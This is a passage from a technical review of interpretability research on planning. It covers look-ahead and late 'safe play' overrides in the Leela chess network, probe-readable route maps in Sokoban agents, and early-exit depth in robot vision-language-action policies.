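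Some of this information passes through head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), which often carries it from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the attention weight between those two squares, one of about 1.5 million in the network. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

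These tests all use hard puzzles that the network solves, and each follows a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines whether the network also compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which is consistent with the two lines competing. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was only weakly readable.

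How much each attention head contributes to look-ahead depends on the line of play. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands elsewhere, especially if the line ends in mate. Another head, L12H17, contributes more in longer lines without a mate. Cruz concedes that the behaviour could be sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. Researchers have also studied this question in agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's attention and MLP modules with sparse approximations that are easier to interpret. They report that the network reasons in parallel, which they relate to the design of its policy head.

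### A readout that can play chess

None of these tests shows which move the network would make if it stopped at layer 8. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, built a lens that does. The ordinary logit lens doesn't fit Leela, because Leela normalises the running total itself after every addition:

$$h'_\ell = \text{LN}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

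$$h_\ell = \text{LN}\big(\alpha h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

The normalisation LN subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. The constant $\alpha$ is about 2.34.

To read a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the output of every later attention and MLP module to zero but keep the normalisations. They drop the later offsets $\beta$ too, because these also add something to the total. Each later step then reduces to

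$$h \leftarrow \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. They recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ each time, and dividing by $\sigma$ cancels $\alpha$. A readout after layer 5 goes through eighteen of these steps, two for each of the nine remaining layers, before all 64 vectors enter the unchanged policy head. They avoided a trained readout because it would learn to hide disagreement with the final move.

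Haoxing Du had earlier tried a similar technique on the Go network Leela Zero in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). Du found channels that kept an interpretable meaning throughout the network, and a very small set of components behind its judgement of ladders, in which one side chases a group of stones across the board. According to Sandmann and colleagues, however, the lens work on Go only measured how much the intermediate outputs diverged.

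The chess readouts are good enough to play. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of readouts played each other from 200 standard openings, once with each colour, always using their top-ranked move. They also ran the readouts as bots on the website Lichess against other bots.

| Readout after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
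| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until layer 11 and then climbs steeply. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points, more than layers 1 to 11 combined. By the usual Elo formula, a player with that advantage is expected to score about 97%.

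The middle layers still matter during the flat stretch. Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's destination was important around layers 10 and 11, even though the readouts had hardly improved since layer 5. Those layers evidently hold information that affects the final move but that the policy head can't yet use to choose better moves.

On 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the typical entropy of the readouts stayed roughly constant rather than falling with depth. Early readouts were about as concentrated as the final one, but on different moves. Sandmann and colleagues compared the rankings of moves using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation with the final ranking was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12. The results were nearly the same when they counted only moves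 that reached the top five at some layer, so the mismatch isn't just noise among bad moves. A minority of positions did settle early.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the top move from layer 4 to layer 8 is a rook move that attacks the black queen. The rook move has 69% of the probability at layer 4. The sacrifice becomes the top move at layer 9 with only 15% and reaches 53% at layer 12. It drops to 33% at layer 13, where a quiet pawn move becomes more probable, and ends at 71% at the last layer.

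### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes an intermediate readout finds a puzzle's solution but the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles *forgotten*. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and their published counts imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten.

For a closer study, they searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for hard ones. The winning line had to last at least three moves, and a weaker network had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%. The correct first move had to rank first at some intermediate layer but not at the last. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The comparison set contained 23,601 hard puzzles that the network solved.

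The final condition is meant to ensure that the network understands the winning line. But it tests the network on later positions, where the win is easier to find, so it can't show that the network had already computed the line at the starting position.

In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct first moves are captures. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. Every other legal move loses. The readouts divide the probability as follows:

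| Readout after | Queen takes on f1 (forces mate) | Three other queen captures | Queen retreats to c8 or d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 29.5% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.7% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 5.8% | 0.6% | 61.7% |

The correct move leads from layer 0 through layer 12, but its lead at layer 0 is weak evidence that the network has solved the position. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability there and three of them lose, so the readout shows little more than a preference for capturing with the queen. Layer 12 is better evidence, because the winning capture is far ahead of the losing ones. At layer 14, the top move is a queen retreat to c8, which had less than 0.1% of the probability at layer 12.

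The value head also misses the win. It gives Black a 96% chance of losing in the puzzle position, but a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen takes on f1. The gap is smaller across the forgotten puzzles, where it gives the player an average 22% chance of winning before the correct move and 76% after it. The value head reads only the last layer, so it can't show whether an earlier layer had detected the win.

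### Look-ahead without the right move

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether look-ahead fails on the forgotten puzzles by repeating the tests of Jenner and colleagues, and found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The square of the third move was again unusually influential. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the queen example, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 cut the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still raising that move's probability even though the network's final output favored a different one.

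Showing that look-ahead had put the correct move in the lead is harder. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed signs of look-ahead and the correct move still led after layer 13. When they zeroed the L12H12 weight, the move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights instead. Zeroing both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums because the information can take other routes. Even so, more than half of these puzzles provide no direct evidence that look-ahead put the move in the lead.

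### A late turn towards safe play

Most of the overriding happens in the last layer, layer 14. After layer 13, the correct move leads in 44% of the forgotten puzzles. Layer 14's attention module raises this to 63%, and its MLP then reduces it to zero.

The zero follows from the definition, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the full network gets it wrong. Among the solved puzzles, the correct move ranks first in 77% after layer 13 and, also by definition, in all of them after layer 14. Across the two sets, the last layer moves the correct move out of first place in about 3,800 puzzles and into first place in about 5,500, so it helps more often than it hurts even on these hard puzzles.

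Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves over aggressive ones. To measure this, they used evaluation terms from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's king or the threats against a player's pieces. For each term $c$, they calculated how much it would change on average if the moves followed a layer's probabilities $\pi_\ell$:

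$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(\text{position after } m) - c(\text{position now})\big]$$

On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle readouts favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late readouts put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network against this tendency. For each term, they computed the direction $v$ in which a small change to a layer's vectors would most increase the full network's preference for that term. They added this direction to the vectors of all 64 squares at strength $\alpha$, measured in multiples of the layer's average vector length. The best setting used $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this setting, the network solved 519 more of the 10,000 general puzzles and lost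 129 that it had solved before. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the setting. Random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that a less cautious network would find many of these moves, but weaker evidence that caution had suppressed a solution the network had already found. The same push solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no readout had solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so some of the benefit would appear even if no earlier layer had found the solution.

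Steering might also work just by favouring captures, checks and sacrifices, however risky they are. Terms that distinguish such moves more sharply tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicts. The exception was the safety of the player's own king, which helped only in the last layers.

Leela learned to imitate a search, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search itself favors the safe move by running it on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. Their explanation is that the network learned a caution that helps in ordinary games and applies it to rare positions where it doesn't.

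In the complete engine, search corrects most of these errors. The engine plays the correct first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine 8 positions, 92% with 128 and 99% with 2,048. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar overrides in language models, where late layers replace a correct answer after false examples in the prompt and no search corrects the error.

### Could the lens create forgotten puzzles?

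The policy head was trained only on the output of layer 14. It may fall back on some default when given vectors from an earlier layer, as the logit lens does in several language models. If that default favours captures and checks, the lens would often rank the right move first by accident, because most puzzle solutions are captures or checks. The puzzle would then count as forgotten if the full network chose a different move. The late turn towards safe play could also be an artefact, because Sandmann and colleagues measured it with the same readouts.

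Several checks make a pure artefact unlikely. The readouts play better at deeper layers, so they carry information about good moves. Keeping the offsets $\beta$ changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly unchanged. Other Leela networks of different sizes also forget puzzles. However, none of these checks rules out a bias towards forcing moves, and the readout after layer 0 in the queen example looks very much like one.

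The causal tests are more convincing because they measure the full network's output rather than the lens readout. Zeroing an attention weight lowers the final probability of the correct move, and steering makes the network play it. These results indicate that the network holds usable information about the correct move when it plays a different one. They don't establish that a middle layer had chosen the correct move in any stronger sense than ranking it first in the readout.

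A useful control would be to count how often the readouts rank a losing capture or check first and later drop it. In one puzzle that the network solves, for example, a queen check that just loses the queen ranks first at layers 9 and 10, before the correct knight sacrifice replaces it. If the readouts drop losing moves much more often than winning ones, forgotten puzzles are an occasional side effect of a correction that usually helps. The 600 Elo points that the last layer adds would fit that explanation.

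Nobody has yet explained how the last MLP carries out the override. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on a single network, and Stockfish's terms are only a rough substitute for whatever features Leela uses. The sparse approximations that Lin and colleagues built for Leela's modules might help identify those features if someone applied them to the forgotten puzzles.

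## Can a plan be read before the agent carries it out?

The chess experiments recovered single later moves from a line of play. An overseer would learn much more from reading an agent's whole route before it takes the first step. The best evidence that this is possible comes from small agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Why a plan was not a safe assumption

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

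Researchers usually associated planning with agents that have an explicit model of their environment and an algorithm for searching through possible futures. A model-free agent has neither and learns by trial and error which actions tend to bring reward. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built such an agent from standard neural-network parts and called it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The DRC solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps of training, compared with 84% for a rival agent that simulates the future with a learned model.

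Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better when given more time to compute, and the DRC did all three. But a large set of learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so these results did not establish what happens inside the network.

The version that later studies examined most closely has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick:

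$$s_{t,n} = f_\theta(i_t,\, s_{t,n-1}), \qquad n = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board at move $t$ and $s$ is the internal state of the three layers. The first tick of each move starts from the state after the last tick of the previous move, so a plan can carry over from one move to the next. Each layer's state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The layers are convolutional, which means they update each square mainly from its neighbours and use the same weights everywhere on the board.

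### A map of future pushes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC of this design that solves 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it would store any plan square by square, and defined two concepts to look for. The first is the direction from which the agent will next enter a given square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. The value of each concept is up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended.

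Bush and colleagues' main probes had only 160 parameters each. To classify a square, a probe took only the 32 numbers at that square's position in one layer and computed one weighted sum for each of the five values. A probe that small can't work out a route by itself. For comparison, they trained baseline probes on the raw board, and they repeated both kinds with a 3×3 patch of squares as input.

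The agent never visits most squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines how many of a probe's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Averaging their published scores over the five values gives these results, where 1 is perfect:

| Input to the probe | Direction of the agent's entry | Direction of the box push |
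|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one position | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one position | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one position | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The wider patch doubles the score on the raw board but raises it only slightly on the agent's internal state, so most of the information about each square is at that square's own position.

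The raw-board baseline is weak because a single square shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the player, and no linear probe on the board can solve the puzzle. The comparison shows that the network has done substantial computation towards a route, but not that its internal state reveals more than a strong human player could predict from the board. An overseer could predict every future move of this agent without a probe by running a copy of it ahead in the game, because the game is deterministic and the trained agent always takes its top-ranked action.

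### How the route takes shape

Decoding the whole board at once gives a map of arrows, which usually link up into paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change from tick to tick. Some paths grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick.

The routes on the maps also changed over time. In one level, the first decoded route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In other levels, two routes initially led to the same target, and one later switched to a free target.

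When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first move, the agent formed a detour. When they removed a wall, opening a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. These are selected examples from levels the researchers designed, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

Average results over 1,000 ordinary episodes support this. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, and the decoded maps became steadily better at predicting what it later did. A plan can therefore be readable well before the agent commits to it, but the agent may still revise it. An overseer who acted on the map from the first tick would sometimes react to a route that the agent was about to drop.

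### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these maps, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. The researchers steered it by adding the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The long route was a path for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

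| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, and their results varied widely from one draw to the next. Any strong disturbance along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe vectors still beat the random ones in every column, but the 56% for boxes at layer 1 is weaker evidence than it appears.

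In a second set of 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target seals off another box at the far end. The agent makes this mistake in every level when it has no extra time to think. Adding the vector for "the agent enters here" at the mouth of the corridor often made the agent move the box aside and solve the level. At layer 2 this worked well, whereas adding the vector for pushing the box aside did no better than adding a random vector. Changing the agent's planned path evidently led later computation to revise the plan for the box.

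The results are weaker on harder puzzles. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, probed a separately trained DRC on levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves fifty steps in advance. They also tried to redirect single moves by setting the probe's output at the relevant square. This changed box moves as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7% and 21%.

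These percentages measure single redirected moves, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of levels solved by the long route. They do show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness for control, since the probe for the agent's steps had a respectable F1 score of 0.72. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. They suspect their edits often failed because each edit changed one square and left contradictory information on the others.

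### The machinery behind the map

A probe mixes many internal numbers, so it can't show how the network builds a route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's 96 channels by hand. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board, which can be viewed as a picture. The team found that 59 channels showed future paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, the bright squares are those from which the agent will push a box to the right.

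The network's weights build such a path in stages:

1. The weights that process the incoming board activate a few squares beside each box and each target.
2. Other weights copy the activation to the next square along, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Separate and weaker weights let a path turn a corner, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.
3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path from running on through them.
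4. If a path hits a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few squares, which gives an alternative branch room to grow.
5. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes then stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network's route then went through the wall.

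Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover ten to fifty moves ahead. This lets the network store two pushes for the same square. If one box has to move right across a square now and another has to move down across it later, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over.

To check that these channels carry the plan from move to move, the researchers erased what they had stored and let the network recompute it from the current board alone. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 11%, and erasing 37 random path channels cut it by 41%.

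Directly editing the channels redirected box moves in 86% of cases and the agent's steps in 53%, compared with 83% and 21% using the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had picked up correlated channels that don't drive behaviour. The evidence is convincing for the agent's steps, but the improvement for boxes is within the margin of error. The highest score, 99.7%, came from the channels that pass the next action to the output. Those channels are almost the action itself, so they are excellent for controlling the agent but give almost no advance warning of what it will do.

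The circuit also helps settle whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues thought the agent's planning resembled a search that runs from both ends at once and evaluates routes as it goes. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value but didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate complete plans and compare them. In the circuit, the strength of a path's activation both marks the route and determines whether the network keeps it.

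As a result, the network can choose a longer route over a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one because that route's activation reached the target more strongly. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The agent normally takes short routes because they are finished first, and the path channels do not appear to measure length.

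The same kinds of channel and connection appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Parts of the behaviour remain unexplained, including how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which route it picks, for no apparent reason.

### What extra thinking time does

Activation spreads only about one square at a time, so a long route needs more ticks than a short one. Bush and colleagues found this in their corridor levels. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To reach that rate, it had to wait two moves at length 10 and three at length 14.

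A second problem is that the activation fades with distance, so the network, which was trained on 10×10 boards, fails on some much larger ones. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25, where it had failed beyond 15×15. Much stronger weights made the activations chaotic.

The agent also gets extra time to plan by delaying its first push. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the decoded plan was worse than at the same moment in other episodes (an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.68), but it then improved faster. Forcing the agent to wait for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. Without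 the extra time, it tended to push its first box too early.

The decoded map gives a better explanation for the agent's circling than a malfunction, which an observer might suspect from the movement alone. The plan is least settled while the agent is circling, so a reading taken then deserves less trust.

### Where the same method found no plan

The success in Sokoban depended on what the probes were trained to predict. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes read a layer's entire state and had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the small ones, but barely outperformed probes on the raw board. The agent stores where things will go, and apparently has no simple list of what it will do at each future moment. Someone who had tested only for action sequences could easily have concluded that the agent didn't plan.

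A recent experiment with automated researchers shows how easy that mistake is to make. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several automated research systems the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without giving them the published answer. Their own system recovered 76% of the findings of Bush and colleagues, but missed that routes grow from both ends. The rival systems recovered 6% to 19% and found almost nothing about how plans form. Du and Chung attribute this to unsuitable probe targets that those systems chose early on.

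The concepts also transferred poorly to Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the agent. Bush and colleagues found little evidence that a DRC agent trained on this game represents its path for the rest of the episode, but small probes could decode which squares it would visit in the next sixteen moves. The decoded paths often ended at a power pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. These results are preliminary, and no interventions show that the agent uses the paths.

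Research on maze-solving networks resembles the Sokoban research more in its subject than in its findings. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, studies of maze-solving networks have often identified representations of the maze or of particular concepts, and paid less attention to plans. Knowing where the network represents the exit or the walls to be doesn't reveal which route the agent will take, particularly if several are open.

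An agent can plan without a memory that lasts from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with 24 processing blocks and no recurrence, so it has to start afresh at every move. Probes for box pushes grew more accurate until about the tenth block and probes for the agent's own path until about the sixteenth, and then both declined. Interventions worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate, so the best place to change a plan was different from the best place to read it.

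### From squares to objects

A robot policy lacks most of the features that made these plans easy to find. Bush and colleagues warn that their one-square probes rely on a match between positions in the network and places in the world, which they don't expect to find in, for example, an ordinary fully connected network that controls simulated limbs. A probe of such a network would have to read a whole layer, making it larger and better able to compute the answer itself.

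VLAs fall somewhere in between. Their image patches form a grid over the camera image rather than the physical scene. One patch can cover both a near object and a far one. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, a patch that shows the mug in one frame may show the table in the next. Concepts tied to objects might therefore carry over to VLAs better than concepts tied to places. A researcher could label each object in a scene with whether the robot will touch it next and where it will end up, then look for those labels in the activations. Because the search for action sequences failed, this seems worth trying before predicting the motor command twenty steps ahead.

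Physics makes the labels less reliable. In Sokoban, a push to the right always moves the box one square to the right, so the agent's future behaviour reflects its plan fairly well. A robot may intend to put a mug on a shelf but drop it on the way. A probe trained on the outcome would then have to predict the slip as well as the intention, and a low score could mean either that the policy had no plan or that the plan failed in execution. The ghosts' movements in Mini PacMan make the future harder to predict in a similar way, and that case suggests using a short horizon.

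Robot policies may also contain less of a plan to find. In Sokoban, a greedy move can make the level unsolvable, and the DRC trained under that pressure for hundreds of millions of steps. Many robot policies instead learn to imitate demonstrations, and a policy can copy a person's next second of movement without representing where the person was going. The non-recurrent Sokoban agent shows that a network can rebuild a long route from each new observation. Testing whether a given robot policy does this requires tasks where the right first movement depends on a later one, such as moving a bowl aside to make room for a mug.

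## At what depth does a robot policy settle on an action?

A large VLA can take several tenths of a second to produce an action, which is slow for a moving robot. To save time, engineers let some policies stop partway through their layers when the remaining ones seem unlikely to change the result, a method called *early exit*. Their measurements are also some of the best evidence on the depth at which a policy settles on an action. If the action decoded at layer 10 is almost the same as the one from layer 28, the layers in between changed it little.

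### Stopping when two layers agree

*A1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA whose vision-language model has 28 language layers. Most policies learn to produce actions only from the last layer, but this one learned to produce them from any layer, because each training step picked a layer at random, decoded an action from it, and scored that action. The same action head was used at every layer.

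When the policy runs, it decodes an action chunk at successive layers and stops at layer $i$ if the chunk has barely changed since the previous check:

$$d\big(A^{(i)}, A^{(i-1)}\big) < \eta_i$$

Here $A^{(i)}$ is the chunk decoded at layer $i$, $d$ is a measure of difference such as the mean absolute deviation, and $\eta_i$ is that layer's threshold. A setting $c$ controls how strongly the policy favours early exits. Zhang and colleagues tested the version with a simple output network on LIBERO, with 500 trials for each of its four groups of tasks:

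| Setting | Computation saved | Success, all tasks | Success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 0% | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| $c = 1.0$ | 15.6% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| $c = 0.7$ | 39.1% | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| $c = 0.4$ | 58.5% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| $c = 0.1$ | 76.6% | 92.3% | 80.4% |

In one episode, the robot had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The policy typically exited at layer 3 or 5 for simple movements, but went on to layer 17 or 25 for turning on the stove or picking up the pot.

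Zhang and colleagues measured how much the chunks changed between layers on the training data, then set each threshold so that a chosen share of cases would exit there. The share for the $k$-th exit is proportional to $c^k$, so with $c = 0.1$ about 90% of the training cases leave at the first permitted exit. Because the thresholds depend on these shares rather than on a fixed standard of agreement, the exit layers show which actions settle sooner than others, but not how settled any of them is. They therefore don't establish that the policy decides simple movements by layer 3.

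The image encoder always runs and takes about 18% of the full computation, so it accounts for most of the 23% that remains at $c = 0.1$. The policy therefore usually acts after only a few language layers, and its success rates suggest that this is enough for most LIBERO tasks, though it does noticeably worse on the long ones. Because training required every layer to produce a usable action, these results don't tell us how early an ordinary policy could produce one.

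A second version of A1 generates its actions by flow matching. Each layer's denoising starts from the previous layer's output instead of fresh noise. This cut the model's running time per episode from 27.5 to 10.5 seconds, with a 96.4% success rate. Reusing the output also makes agreement between layers weaker evidence that the policy has settled on an action, because each layer starts from the action it will be compared with.

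### Stopping when the route looks right

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *DeeAD*, tested early exit on ORION, a 32-layer driving VLA that outputs the path a car should follow. ORION had not been trained for early exit, and they did not retrain it. They decoded its intermediate layers with its own trajectory head. Instead of comparing layers, they stopped the computation once the decoded path was close enough to a reference route from a navigation system.

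Before designing the rule, they decoded every layer in 640 scenes from a driving simulator. They report the first layer at which the car's planned position two seconds ahead came within 2 metres of the final plan:

| First layer within 2 m | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.3% |
| 13–16 | 13.8% |
| 17–23 | 6.6% |
| 24–25 | 29.5% |
| 26–31 | 14.5% |
| 32 (the last) | 35.3% |

If we take the results at face value, the last layer moved the planned position by at least 2 metres in more than a third of the scenes. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' description of a plan that gradually stabilises. They report that neighbouring layers after layer 13 usually differ by less than 1.6 metres. But that figure comes from five example scenes and leaves out "rare re-routing spikes", which anyone looking for a late change of plan would want to see.

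It is also unclear what the distances are measured from. In one of the five examples, the distance grows after layer 25 and exceeds 10 metres at the last layer, where the distance to the final plan would have to be zero. Hu and colleagues must have measured that example against something else, perhaps the reference route, and may have done the same for the 640 scenes. If they used the route, the plan in that example was nearer to it at layer 25 and moved away over the last seven layers, which could be a mistaken late override or a sensible detour around an obstacle.

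With a tolerance of half a metre, the exit rule skipped 21.3% of the layers. The average path error fell from 0.67 to 0.58 metres, and the rate of predicted collisions fell from 0.47% to 0.42%. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the rule skipped 28% of the layers and cut the response time from 381 to 270 milliseconds, but the path error rose to 1.13 metres. The collision rate at that tolerance was 0.45% in the main results and 0.60% in a second set of results in the same paper. Always stopping at the same layer skipped 27.5% of the layers but raised the collision rate to 1.07%.

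The exit rule has access to the reference route, so it can select plans that agree with outside information about where the car should go. The gains at half a metre therefore don't necessarily show that ORION's late layers spoil good plans. The tests also only compared these paths with recorded driving, and the car never drove them.

### Separate exits for seeing and moving

A1's flow-matching version cuts the vision-language model and the action expert at the same depth. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (Izzo, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) gives each part its own exits. The researchers used π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, without changing either policy's weights. At each exit they added one transformer block, trained to imitate the full-depth policy's output. These blocks are trained readouts, but they are more powerful than the tuned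 lens because each can do some further processing of its own.

The two kinds of early exit test different things because they shorten different computations. When the vision-language model exits early, it does less processing of the image and instruction, but the action expert can still continue to deeper layers. An early exit from the action expert shortens the calculation of the action at every denoising step.

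On LIBERO, stopping both parts of π0.5 at layer 14 of 18 and taking two denoising steps instead of ten cut its response time from 0.54 to 0.10 seconds and lowered its success rate from 87.6% to 86.7%. SmolVLA's success rate on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, rose from 60.7% to 74.9% with half its layers and three denoising steps. Much of that gain may come from using fewer denoising steps, because that change alone also helped on many tasks.

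These averages hide severe failures on individual tasks. SmolVLA still succeeded in every trial of a hammer task when it exited the vision-language model at layer 4, but exiting the action expert at layer 4 cut its success from 93% to 7%. When it had to open a tap, exiting the action expert at layer 8 did no harm, but exiting the vision-language model at layer 4 cut success from 100% to zero. Skipping only the last four layers of π0.5's action expert cut its success on a pick-and-place task from 67% to 7%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, but the differences are far too large to be chance. Izzo and colleagues suggest that precise contact depends on the action expert's late layers and that small or obstructed targets depend on those of the vision-language model. If they are right, a single settling depth would be a poor description of a whole policy.

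They also tried sending the intermediate vectors directly to the unchanged action head. In the action expert, the trained blocks beat this method by up to 86 percentage points. The middle layers evidently contain much of what a good action needs, but in a form the action head can't use. An action lens applied there could therefore make a policy look undecided when it isn't. In π0.5's vision-language model, however, the deeper exits worked better without the trained blocks.

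### What the layers contribute

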